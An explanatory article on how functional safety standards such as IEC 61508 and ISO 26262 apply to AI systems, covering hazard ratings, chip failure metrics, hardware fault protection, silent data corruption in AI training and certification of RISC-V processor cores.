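# Shared safety standards and certification for AI hardware and software

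## How functional safety works, from hazard to certificate

Safety standards for electronic systems are published requirements that engineers, customers and regulators use to judge whether a device that could injure someone is safe enough to use. Carmakers, railways, chemical plants and machine builders have used them for decades. In all these industries, engineers identify what could go wrong, grade how much protection each danger needs, and often have an outside body check the evidence. They call this approach functional safety. It was developed before modern artificial intelligence (AI), and standards committees are now working out how far it applies to products that contain AI.

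An AI system that acts in the physical world, such as a delivery robot, has several layers, usually from different suppliers. A chip does the arithmetic. Firmware (the small programs that start and manage the chip) and an operating system run directly on it. Machine-learning libraries, the next layer up, turn the description of a neural network into instructions for the chip. The learned model runs on top of these libraries, and its behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. The outermost layer is the product itself, with its sensors, motors and brakes. A flipped bit in the chip's memory, a scheduling error in the operating system or a model's misreading of a camera image can each cause the robot to make the same wrong movement.

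Each of these suppliers sells into many industries, and the rules differ by industry. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Andrew Johnston, a safety engineer at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, describes the result as "standards paralysis," in which robot builders face several documents with similar but different requirements. Adam White of the chipmaker Infineon says the company is still working out which parts of a humanoid robot need functional safety, and whether the power electronics need it as well as the microcontroller. One standard for every layer would give all these suppliers the same definitions and kinds of evidence. A robot builder could then use a chipmaker's failure figures directly in its safety argument, and an assessor could follow one line of reasoning from the chip to the moving arm.

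### Safety that depends on something working

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the standard that underlies most of this field. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings may protect against the same danger, but it is not functional safety. In the guide, functional safety is one of several methods, and the IEC gives priority to designs that remove the danger altogether.

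A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, limits the term to hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. But an emergency brake can also stop a car when every component works as designed, because the camera has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such shortcomings of specification and performance.

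The guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake. Hazard analysis establishes the safety function, which is what the protection must do. In this case, once the cover has risen 5 mm, the blade must stop within one second. Risk assessment establishes the safety integrity, which is how dependable the protection must be. This depends on whether a failure would cause a bruise or an amputation, and on whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Both requirements apply to the switch, circuit, motor and brake as a whole, in the place where people use the machine.

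Two kinds of fault can make the protection fail. A random hardware fault is a physical event in a component, such as a transistor wearing out or a bit flipping in memory. Engineers can't predict which chip it will affect, but they can estimate its rate across many chips. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or software. Every copy of the product contains it, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Most of the causes of dangerous failure that the IEC lists are systematic, such as wrong specifications, safety functions missing from the specification, and software errors.

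### One parent and its sector standards

IEC 61508 has seven parts. The first four, which cover general requirements, hardware, software and definitions, are a "basic safety publication", so IEC committees must build on them wherever practicable when they write standards for their own industries. A sector standard keeps the same principles, uses the industry's vocabulary and can simplify requirements where established practice allows it. Companies can also apply IEC 61508 directly if their industry has no standard of its own. The second edition (IEC, 2010) replaced the 1998 original and is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecasts a third edition for early 2027.

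The best-known standard derived from IEC 61508 is ISO 26262, which Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, describe as its adaptation to the electronics in road vehicles. The 2011 edition covered only passenger cars, and the 2018 edition covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. Other derived standards include IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. It is less clear whether the medical standard IEC 60601 belongs in this group. A poster from the instrument maker PR electronics includes it, but the text of IEC 61508 is the better authority, and part 4, as Estonia's standards body EVS (2010) reproduces it, excludes medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601 from the standard's scope.

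### An emergency brake that fires without cause

Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list the ways a system can malfunction, pair each with the driving situations where it might happen, and rate every combination for severity, exposure and controllability. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

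Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 120 km/h on a dry motorway, with another car one second behind. A fault in the control unit applies the brakes fully, slowing the car at about 9 m/s², although the road ahead is clear.

Severity measures the injury that would follow. S1 stands for light or moderate injuries, S2 for severe but probably survivable injuries, and S3 for injuries that are fatal or leave survival uncertain. The driver behind needs time to react. Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022) assumed 1.55 seconds for an attentive driver in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, a study of truck platoons for a European research project. In that time the front car slows by 9 × 1.55, or about 14 m/s. Even if the second driver then brakes just as hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 50 km/h. Pezzano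 and colleagues rated a rear-end impact at 46 km/h as S3, though they had decided in advance to rate every collision S3. S3 is a reasonable choice here too.

Exposure measures how often people are in the situation. The analysis leaves out how often the brake fails because its purpose is to decide how low that failure rate must be. For most drivers, an E1 situation arises less than once a year and an E2 situation a few times a year. E3 means about once a month, or 1% to 10% of driving time, and E4 means almost every drive, or more than 10% of driving time. Motorway driving with a car behind is E4.

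Controllability measures whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers can; at C2, at least 90%; at C3, fewer than 90%. The driver who matters in this case is the one behind, and some school physics shows what that driver would have to do. Let both cars travel at speed v, let the front car brake at a, and let the second driver start g seconds behind, react after r seconds and brake at b. The second car stops in time if the distance it needs, vr + v²/2b, is no more than the distance available, vg + v²/2a. Solving for the least braking that suffices gives:

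1/b = 1/a − 2(r − g)/v

With v = 33.3 m/s, a = 9, r = 1.55 and g = 1, b comes to 12.8 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Hardly any driver could avoid the crash, so the rating is C3. (For a truck that brakes at 3.5 m/s² from 90 km/h, the formula gives 4.1, close to the 4.2 that Pezzano and colleagues report for that case.)

The engineers then look up the combination. For the highest severity, S3, ISO 26262 assigns these levels:

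| Controllability | E4 | E3 | E2 | E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers avoid harm) | D | C | B | A |
| C2 (at least 90%) | C | B | A | QM |
| C1 (at least 99%) | B | A | QM | QM |

QM stands for quality management, meaning that ordinary good practice is enough and the standard's ASIL requirements do not apply. In the full table, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The false emergency stop scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, the only combination in the table that gives ASIL D. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, drew up 201 driving situations and also rated unintended deceleration ASIL D.

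If the designers limit the automatic brake to 3.5 m/s², the driver behind has to brake at only 4.0 m/s² to stay clear. Pezzano and colleagues put anything from 3.1 to 5.0 m/s² in class C1 for drivers behind the platoon. The sum therefore falls to 8, which lowers the emergency-braking function's ASIL by two levels, from D to B. But in a real emergency, the car would need about 159 metres to stop instead of 62.

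Rigour is still needed, because something must guarantee the limit even when the control unit fails. Pezzano and colleagues capped their platooning function at 3.5 m/s² in the same way, and made the truck's braking system responsible for enforcing the cap, at ASIL D.

An ASIL reflects how often a situation occurs, so a more dangerous situation can get a lower level if it is rarer. In the truck study, a gap of at least one second behind the platoon was rated E4 and led to ASIL B. A crash is harder to avoid at a gap of under one second, but that situation was rated E3 and led to ASIL A because fewer vehicles follow that closely. ISO 26262 gives each hazard the highest level that any of its situations produces.

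Removing the driver changes the results of the hazard analysis more than any adjustment of the brakes. With a driver responsible in every truck, Pezzano and colleagues analysed 43 cases and found that only two needed an ASIL. For a version with driverless following trucks and gaps as short as 0.3 seconds, they analysed 208 cases and derived 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D. A safety goal is the top-level requirement that addresses a hazard, such as preventing unintended deceleration. The shorter gaps and the wider range of automated tasks account for part of the rise, but the following trucks also lacked a driver, who had been the main basis for rating hazards as controllable.

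The method's weak point is its dependence on judgement. Becker and colleagues report that two analysts agreed on the severity and exposure of unintended acceleration in heavy motorway traffic, but not on whether to rate it C2 or C3. For a severe and common situation, that rating determines whether the hazard is ASIL C or ASIL D. Sini and Violante say the analysis relies mainly on human brainstorming and is not repeatable or objective enough. They propose running the failures in a vehicle simulator to calculate speed differences and times to collision, which helps with rating severity and controllability. However, someone still has to choose the situations, and their demonstration, on an emergency brake, omits the case in which the brake fires without cause.

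### Numbers for random faults, methods for systematic ones

IEC 61508 grades safety functions on its own scale of safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and assigns each level a band of failure rates. The bands come from the glossary of the software company itemis. The third column converts each band's upper limit into years of continuous running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in about | Chance of failure per demand |
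|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The hourly rates apply to functions that operate often or continuously. Such strict limits seem easier to justify for a fleet than for one machine. A million robots that each run 1,000 hours a year accumulate a billion hours, and the upper limit of SIL 3 would allow 100 dangerous failures in that time.

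The last column is for protection that rarely has to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains that engineers derive the target from how often the plant will need the protection and how often an accident would be tolerable. If the plant needs the shutdown once in ten years and people would tolerate one accident in 2,000 years, the shutdown may fail once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which is within SIL 2.

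SILs and ASILs do not correspond exactly. An ASIL accounts for the road user's chance of avoiding harm, and ISO 26262 sets its numerical targets separately, as hardware failure metrics.

The figures in the table refer to random hardware faults, which can be meaningfully quantified because components of the same type fail at a rate that engineers can observe. Failures in separate parts are often close to independent, so engineers can estimate how much duplication improves safety. If each of two shutdown channels fails independently on one occasion in a thousand, both fail together on one occasion in a million.

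A software mistake is different because, if both channels run the same program, both make the same error at the same moment. How often the mistake does harm depends on how often its triggering conditions occur, but engineers who knew those conditions would already have corrected it. Testing cannot rule out such mistakes either, since, as IEC notes, these systems are too complex for all possible behaviour to be tested in practice.

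The standards therefore prescribe how people must work, with stricter demands at higher levels. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists what ISO 26262 requires for software: written safety requirements, verification of each unit and of the assembled software, tests of the embedded software, control over changes, and grounds for confidence in the tools. The ASIL also determines how independent the checking must be. Independence matters because a designer who misunderstood the problem will probably misread the test results in the same way, and a reviewer from outside the project is less likely to share the misunderstanding.

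A SIL requires more than a low failure rate. The automation company ABB lists three conditions that a safety function must meet together: a low enough failure rate, a hardware architecture that tolerates faults, and adequate measures in every element against systematic faults, such as design errors.

Following the prescribed methods is still only indirect evidence, because it shows that competent people took care but not how many mistakes remain. Itemis holds that probabilities are not meaningful for systematic faults, but specialists in software reliability disagree. In Salako and Muhammad's approach, an assessor draws cautious statistical conclusions from a program's record of successes and failures in use. They also show that if the record counts errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can end up dangerously optimistic even when trying to be conservative.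 An emergency braking system, for example, can stop for no reason or fail to stop for a child, and a single total doesn't show how many of each error it made.

### Who checks, and what a certificate covers

Everyday speech uses "tested", "inspected", "certified" and "accredited" almost interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, gives each a separate meaning:

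| Activity | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring a characteristic by a set procedure, e.g. how long a faulty brake takes to release | A laboratory, either the maker's own or an outside one |
| Inspection | Examining an item and judging whether it meets requirements, in part by professional judgement | An inspection body, a buyer or the maker |
| Certification | Stating formally, as a third party, that the item meets stated requirements | A certification body, such as TÜV SÜD or UL |
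| Accreditation | Stating formally that a laboratory, inspection body or certification body is competent and impartial | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain |

In this vocabulary, assessors fall into three groups according to their interest in the outcome. The first party makes or supplies the item, and its own statement of conformity is called a declaration. A second party, such as a purchaser, has a user's interest in the item. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest, and only a third party can certify. An outside consultant who checks a product on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control still counts as first party, however thorough the work.

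Accreditation is a check on the bodies that issue certificates. JASANZ's *What’s the difference between accreditation and certification?* uses the example of a dairy farm that wants a certificate for its milk. JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, assesses the certification body, not the milk, and the farm can then look for a certification body that has passed. The organisations that write the standards do not take part in this process. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) states that the commission has no mark to show its approval and accepts no responsibility for equipment that others declare to be in conformity. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee in itself, and each sector's law decides separately whether a car or a medical device may be sold.

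Product certification covers one identified item, such as a particular version of a brake controller, and the requirements it meets. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page on the draft third edition of IEC 61508, notes that engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that this does not give the part a final safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL applies to the complete function, from sensor to brake, which limits what a component's certificate can establish.

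Process certification covers how a company develops its products. Matthew Graham of Cadence, which sells chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that customers press the company for certified tools and design flows, which they use in certifying their own devices. Such a certificate makes a class of systematic faults less likely, but it does not establish that the engineers followed the process on a given chip or that the chip is correct.

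Management-system certification is broader still. It covers how an organisation manages areas such as quality, the environment or health and safety. UKAS's *Development Services Accredited Conformity Assessments* (2022) lists a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for the bodies that grant it. Buyers often assume this certification proves more than it does. Quality Magazine warns that a laboratory's certificate under ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, does not satisfy ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for technical competence in testing. Similarly, an ISO 9001 certificate held by the maker of the emergency brake is no evidence that the brake meets ASIL D.

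## How a chip earns a safety rating

To show that the emergency brake meets ASIL D, its builders need evidence about every part, including the chip that decides when to brake. For random hardware faults, most of that evidence is a calculation. Engineers list the ways the chip can fail, estimate how often each failure will occur, and subtract the share that the chip's own checks catch. They then compare the remainder with targets in ISO 26262. The calculation excludes design errors in the silicon because those are systematic faults.

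Engineers call the calculation a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). They measure failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

### Filling in the table

A new chip has no field record, and makers rarely get back all the parts that fail, so they usually take raw failure rates from reliability handbooks. Rajaram's *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates* compares two of them. SN 29500, from Siemens, starts with a reference rate for the type of component and its number of transistors, then scales it for temperature, voltage and current. IEC TR 62380 adds up separate terms for the silicon, the package and electrical overstress. That handbook is obsolete, but the semiconductor guidance in Part 11 of ISO 26262 uses its model. Rajaram, who works at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, considers SN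 29500 too optimistic because it ignores the solder joints between chip and board. Two similar chips can therefore have different estimated rates, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which handbook each maker used.

Engineers then divide the raw rate among the blocks of the chip, often by area, and describe what goes wrong when each block fails. Against each failure they enter a safety mechanism, meaning a technical measure that detects or controls the fault, and its diagnostic coverage, the share of those faults that the mechanism catches. These are four rows from an example processor in a tutorial by Kalia and Keffer, in *Making Autonomous Cars Safer*:

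| Block | Failure | Safety mechanism | Permanent faults caught | Transient faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register bank | Corrupt data | Software self-test | 95% | 0% |
| Multiplier | Wrong result | Redundant hardware, range check | 90% | 90% |
| Instruction decoder | Wrong instruction flow | Control-flow check, watchdog timer | 60% | 60% |
| Pipeline controller | Wrong instruction flow | Control-flow check, watchdog timer | 40% | 40% |

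The self-test runs only at intervals, so it detects a permanently broken register but misses a bit that flips once and is soon overwritten. Over the whole processor, the mechanisms in the example cover about 60% of permanent faults and 53% of transient ones, below the 90% that even ASIL B requires.

Filling in such a table is slow. Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, argue that the main cost of certification is this kind of analysis and documentation, not the protective hardware.

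### Three metrics and their targets

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the failure rate that cannot defeat the safety function on its own. With λᵢ for the rate of failure mode i and DCᵢ for its diagnostic coverage, Armato, Kehl and Fischer (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics*, give it as:

SPFM = 1 − Σ(1 − DCᵢ)λᵢ / Σλᵢ

The faults in the top of the fraction are either single-point faults, which have no safety mechanism against them, or residual faults, which their safety mechanism fails to catch.

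Safety mechanisms can break too. Texas Instruments (2023) explains that a fault in diagnostic hardware is latent because nothing reveals it in normal operation. It comes to light only when the hardware that it should have been checking fails as well. The latent fault metric (LFM) leaves out the faults that are dangerous on their own and asks how much of the rest could stay hidden:

LFM = 1 − Σλ(latent) / Σ(λ − λ(single-point) − λ(residual))

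Both of these are percentages. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an absolute rate, the average number of dangerous failures per hour over the product's life. In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) derives it from the probability of each combination of faults. For parts that work in series, and for the low rates typical of electronics, the result is close to:

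PMHF ≈ Σλᵢ(1 − DCᵢ) + Σλᵢ·DCᵢ·Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the probability that the safety mechanism has already failed when the part it protects fails. In the article's power-steering example, the circuit that drives the motor fails at 28 FIT, and a check on the motor current catches 90% of those failures. The other 10% contribute 2.8 FIT. The 25.2 FIT that the check catches matter only if the check is broken. If the check fails at 100 FIT and nobody tests it during a vehicle life of 9,500 hours, the probability that it is broken reaches about 0.001 by the end, which adds roughly 0.02 FIT. Uncaught faults account for 99.98% of the total in the article's full calculation.

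Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* gives the targets from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

The standard also allows engineers to examine each cause of a dangerous failure separately instead of calculating a PMHF, though Infineon uses the PMHF.

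### When 99% is not enough

Suppose a chip has 2,000 FIT of faults that could affect the brake, and its safety mechanisms catch 99% of them. The chip exactly meets the SPFM target for ASIL D, but the remaining 1% is 20 FIT, twice the absolute limit of 10 FIT. To get below that limit, the mechanisms would have to catch more than 99.5% of the faults.

A small chip can have the opposite problem. For one of its car-network chips, the TLIN1431-Q1, Texas Instruments (2022) estimates a total failure rate of only 17.88 FIT, mostly from the package. Its safety mechanisms leave 3.44 FIT uncaught, well under the ASIL D limit, but its SPFM is 80.77%, too low even for ASIL B.

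The two targets coincide at 1,000 FIT, where 99% coverage leaves exactly 10 FIT. Above that, the absolute limit is stricter, and the coverage needed is 1 − 10/λ. A chip with 10,000 FIT of relevant faults would need 99.9%. This is hard for large AI chips to meet because the handbook rates rise with the number of transistors, and these chips have billions. The 10 FIT must also cover the complete braking function, including its sensors and actuators. Kalia and Keffer show the limit shrinking at lower levels of the design, to less than 1 FIT for some elements and less than 0.1 FIT for others. With a limit of 1 FIT, the 2,000 FIT chip would need 99.95% coverage.

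Nobody can measure coverage that precisely by looking at a circuit diagram. Engineers instead simulate the chip, insert faults one at a time, and record whether each one is harmless, dangerous but detected, or dangerous and undetected. ISO 26262 recommends this fault injection for ASIL A and B and highly recommends it for C and D, according to Forey and Kerscher, in *Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262-Compliant Automotive Designs*. A big chip has too many possible faults to try them all, so engineers take a random sample. Armato and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker Bosch, use this formula for its size:

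n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, t a constant (1.96 for 95% confidence), and p the proportion the engineers expect to find. With a million possible faults, a margin of one percentage point and the most cautious value of p, 0.5, a sample of about 9,500 faults is enough. But one percentage point of 2,000 FIT is 20 FIT, double the ASIL D allowance. A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 490,000 faults, or 37,000 if the engineers can justify expecting that only 1% escape. The sample also doesn't cover conditions that the simulated workload never produces.

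ISO 26262 gives no method for carrying such uncertainty through to the final metric. Armato and colleagues propose one. For one part of a processor with an ASIL B target, they find an uncertainty of 0.53% in the SPFM, enough to turn a narrow pass into a fail. On a large chip with an ASIL D target, an uncertainty of that size would be as large as the allowance.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) warned that self-driving hardware is so complex that many of the standard's detailed techniques become very burdensome or even impossible. Designers can work around this by keeping the safety function on a small, well-protected part of the chip, comparing the outputs of separate chips, or showing that many faults in the rest of the chip do no harm.

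### What the protection costs

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory. The chip calculates check bits from each word of data, stores them with the word, and recalculates them when it reads the word back. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, by Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, analysed a small memory buffer in which every 32 data bits needed 7 check bits, or 22% more storage.

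ECC does not protect the buffer's control logic or the decoder, which is the circuit that checks each word as it leaves the memory. Grosse and colleagues assumed that ECC catches 99.9% of faults in the memory cells, yet their cautious first estimate of the buffer's SPFM was only 85.35%. A closer analysis showed that about half the faults in the decoder were harmless, which helped raise the figure to 90.60%. Enlarging the buffer from 16 entries to 1,024 raised the SPFM to 97.17%, because well-protected memory cells then made up a larger share of the buffer. AI chips benefit from this effect because they hold a lot of memory, but even the larger buffer missed the ASIL D target because of its unprotected logic.

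Lockstep protects a processor by running the same instructions on two cores, often a few clock cycles apart so that a single voltage dip does not corrupt both in the same way. A comparator raises an alarm when their outputs differ. Because a mismatch does not show which core is wrong, the system must then stop, repeat the work or switch to a backup. The second core takes about as much area and power as the first and adds no speed. That is acceptable for a small controller. Andes Technology says its RISC-V core with lockstep and ECC has an ASIL D certificate. On an AI accelerator, where arithmetic units fill much of the chip, this duplication would roughly halve the useful work. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a neural-network accelerator for satellites, makes redundancy an optional mode, so it can run some tasks at full speed.

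A built-in self-test takes time to run. The chip feeds known patterns through its own circuits, typically at power-up, and compares the results with stored answers. Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* notes that voltage monitors usually get a self-test as well, since the monitor can fail too. Self-test is therefore the main way to find latent faults, but a test at power-up cannot catch a bit that flips later in the journey.

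A watchdog is a timer that the software must reset at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a safe state. Watchdogs need very little silicon, but they can't detect a program that produces wrong numbers while still resetting the timer on schedule.

Many large chips also contain a safety island, a small separate processor that monitors the rest of the chip and can shut it down. The island usually has its own lockstep and ECC, and adding one costs much less than duplicating everything on the chip. But it can only act on errors it can detect, and a wrong answer from a neural network may look plausible.

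Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work, can be verified with a checksum, which takes less computation than duplicating the work. If C = AB, then adding up the rows of C must give the same result as adding up the rows of A and multiplying that single row by B. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. Because computers round their results, the two sums can differ even when nothing has gone wrong, so engineers must choose how large a difference counts as an error. *ReaLM* (2025) rates both the checksum and full redundancy as high in detection but finds that the checksum has lower hardware overhead. In its basic form, the method makes the chip redo work even for errors that would have made no difference.

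### Which flipped bits matter to a neural network

How much protection an AI chip needs depends on how many faults would change its output. Neural networks add up thousands of products, so a small error in one of them often leaves the output unchanged. The size of the error depends on which bit a fault flips. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives 1.7 × 10³⁸.

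Researchers test this by injecting faults into running models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes LLMFI, a tool for language models that lets experimenters choose the type of fault and where and when it occurs in the model, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to code generation.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the stored 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Each bit had a 3-in-10,000 chance of flipping. If the experiment covered all the weights in the model's main layers, that is about 200,000 flips per trial. In most of the 500 trials, the model still predicted text almost as well as before, but in 26 (5.2%) it collapsed. Replaying the flips one by one from representative collapses revealed single bits that could ruin the model on their own.

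If single bits of this kind caused all 26 collapses, only about one random flip in four million would cause a collapse. The failure table could then class most flips as harmless, and harmless faults do not count against the SPFM or the PMHF. But the experiment tested one small model and counted only gross failures. A flip that leaves average performance intact could still make an emergency braking system miss a pedestrian.

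The dangerous faults may also be predictable. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) injected faults into a small image-type accelerator workload of the kind run on edge devices, and found that the faults that changed the answer clustered in the largest multiplications. Checking about a quarter of the multiplications in the network's dense layers, or 5% of those in the whole network, would have caught every wrong classification in the experiment. According to the study, the proportion to check will differ for other networks and chips, so each product would need its own fault-injection campaign.

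### Silent errors in the data centre

Data-centre operators use the term "silent data corruption" for hardware returning a wrong result without any error signal. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports figures from Meta, which found it on roughly one machine in 1,000 and expects an event every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. By comparison, Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, so most failures in a data centre are noticed.

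Silent errors are still frequent by automotive standards. On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, one event every one to two weeks would be about 180 to 360 FIT per chip. The ASIL D limit is 10 FIT, but the comparison is rough because that limit counts only dangerous failures, while the cluster figure includes events that may have done no harm. An average rate also hides how the errors are distributed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes them mostly to latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress, and a machine that has begun to produce errors continues to corrupt results. The constant failure rate in an FMEDA therefore describes a group of equally reliable machines better than a group in which a few are defective.

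In training, such an error can outlast the fault that caused it. The same study found that the loss, the usual measure of training progress, stayed similar while the model's weights drifted away from those of a fault-free run. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused invalid numbers or brief spikes in the loss, which an operator might notice, and others permanently changed the parameters. A random hardware fault can thus become a systematic one, because every robot that runs the finished model receives the same altered weights.

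Altenbernd and colleagues limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step. *TrainSDC* (2026) measured how much a similar approach catches. It corrupted 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values at a time while training two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and counted how often its checks called for a repeat of the step before the weights changed:

| Values corrupted | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
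|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All trials | 71% | 63% |

There was one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. The detection rates are below the 90% target for an ASIL B chip, but they measure something different because they count harmless and damaging corruptions equally.

Data-centre chips share some protection with automotive ones. ReaLM assumes that ECC handles memory faults and concentrates on errors in the arithmetic. Operators can also run self-tests between jobs and restart a failed run from a saved copy. These chips generally lack lockstep for the main arithmetic units, a safety island that can bring a machine to a safe state, and an FMEDA that a customer could use in a safety argument. Losing an hour of a training run is tolerable, but a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres in a second, so its chip has to detect a fault and respond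 while braking can still help.

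## What open chip designs add

The chip that decides when to brake contains at least one processor core, the circuit that carries out a program's instructions. Many chipmakers license their cores from a specialist supplier, of which Arm is the best known. Open designs are an alternative, and their supporters argue that openness makes safety easier to demonstrate. Four parts of a processor can be open, and a supplier can open one while keeping the others closed:

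| Part | What outsiders can do if it is open | Usual position for a certified RISC-V core |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set architecture (ISA) | Build a compatible processor and write software for it | Open |
| Source design of the circuit | Inspect the circuit, look for flaws and change it | Licensed to customers |
| Compiler and other tools | See how a program becomes machine instructions | Open-source base, commercial safety edition |
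| Safety evidence | Check the failure analysis and its assumptions | Supplied to customers, on terms to check before buying |

An instruction set architecture (ISA) is the published specification of which instructions a processor can execute and what each one does. RISC-V is an open ISA, so anyone can build a processor that implements it without paying a royalty. RISC-V International, the non-profit that maintains it, designs no processors itself and leaves certification to the companies that do, as its *Take the Open Road* explains. Those companies need not disclose how they build their chips, according to Richmond, Hunter and Dooks in *Software Readiness and Long-Term Maintainability for RISC-V in Safety-Critical Automotive Systems*, a white paper from the consultancy Codethink.

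The ISA also leaves out the main protection against random faults. RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025) records that RISC-V standardises neither redundancy, such as lockstep, nor error correction. Two processors can therefore both conform to RISC-V even if only one can detect a flipped bit. The group preparing a white paper on functional safety did not count this as a gap. When committee members asked whether the paper could serve as a checklist for new specifications, the presenter replied that safety applications are too diverse for a single list.

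### Which cores have certificates

Most certified RISC-V cores are commercial products. Their makers have announced these results under ISO 26262:

| Core | Maker | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N25F-SE | Andes | SGS-TÜV Saar | ASIL B (2022) |
| AIRISC-SAFETY | Fraunhofer IMS | SGS-TÜV Saar | "ASIL-D ready" (2022) |
| D45-SE | Andes | SGS TÜV | ASIL D (2025) |
| L735 | Codasip | TÜV SÜD | ASIL B (2025) |
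| L739 | Codasip | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D (2025) |
| D23-SE | Andes | SGS | ASIL B and ASIL D (2026) |
| E6-AB | SiFive | SGS-TÜV | "ASIL B Ready" |

Andes said the N25F-SE was the first RISC-V core certified as fully compliant with ISO 26262 (Flaherty, 2022, *Andes claims first RISC-V CPU IP with full ISO 26262 compliance*). The later Andes results come from the company's own announcements, with the D45-SE covered in Andes Technology (2025) and the D23-SE in an August 2026 press release carried by the trade site Design & Reuse. The Codasip results come from *Codasip Secures TÜV SÜD Functional Safety Approval for L735 (ASIL-B) and L739* (Cox, 2025).

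A "Ready" result is less than full certification. SiFive says its result for the E6-AB confirms only that the core's safety architecture can meet the ASIL B targets for single-point and latent faults. This was the first of several checks, which also include an audit and a full safety assessment. In a separate press release, SiFive says its automotive series is certified to ISO 26262, and Richmond and colleagues date the certification of SiFive's 64-bit S7-AD core to 2024.

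A headline can also leave unclear whether a process or a product was certified. In February 2024, Codasip (2024) announced that it had "achieved certification" for ISO 26262, but TÜV SÜD had assessed its development processes, guidelines and work instructions. Certificates for two cores followed 20 months later.

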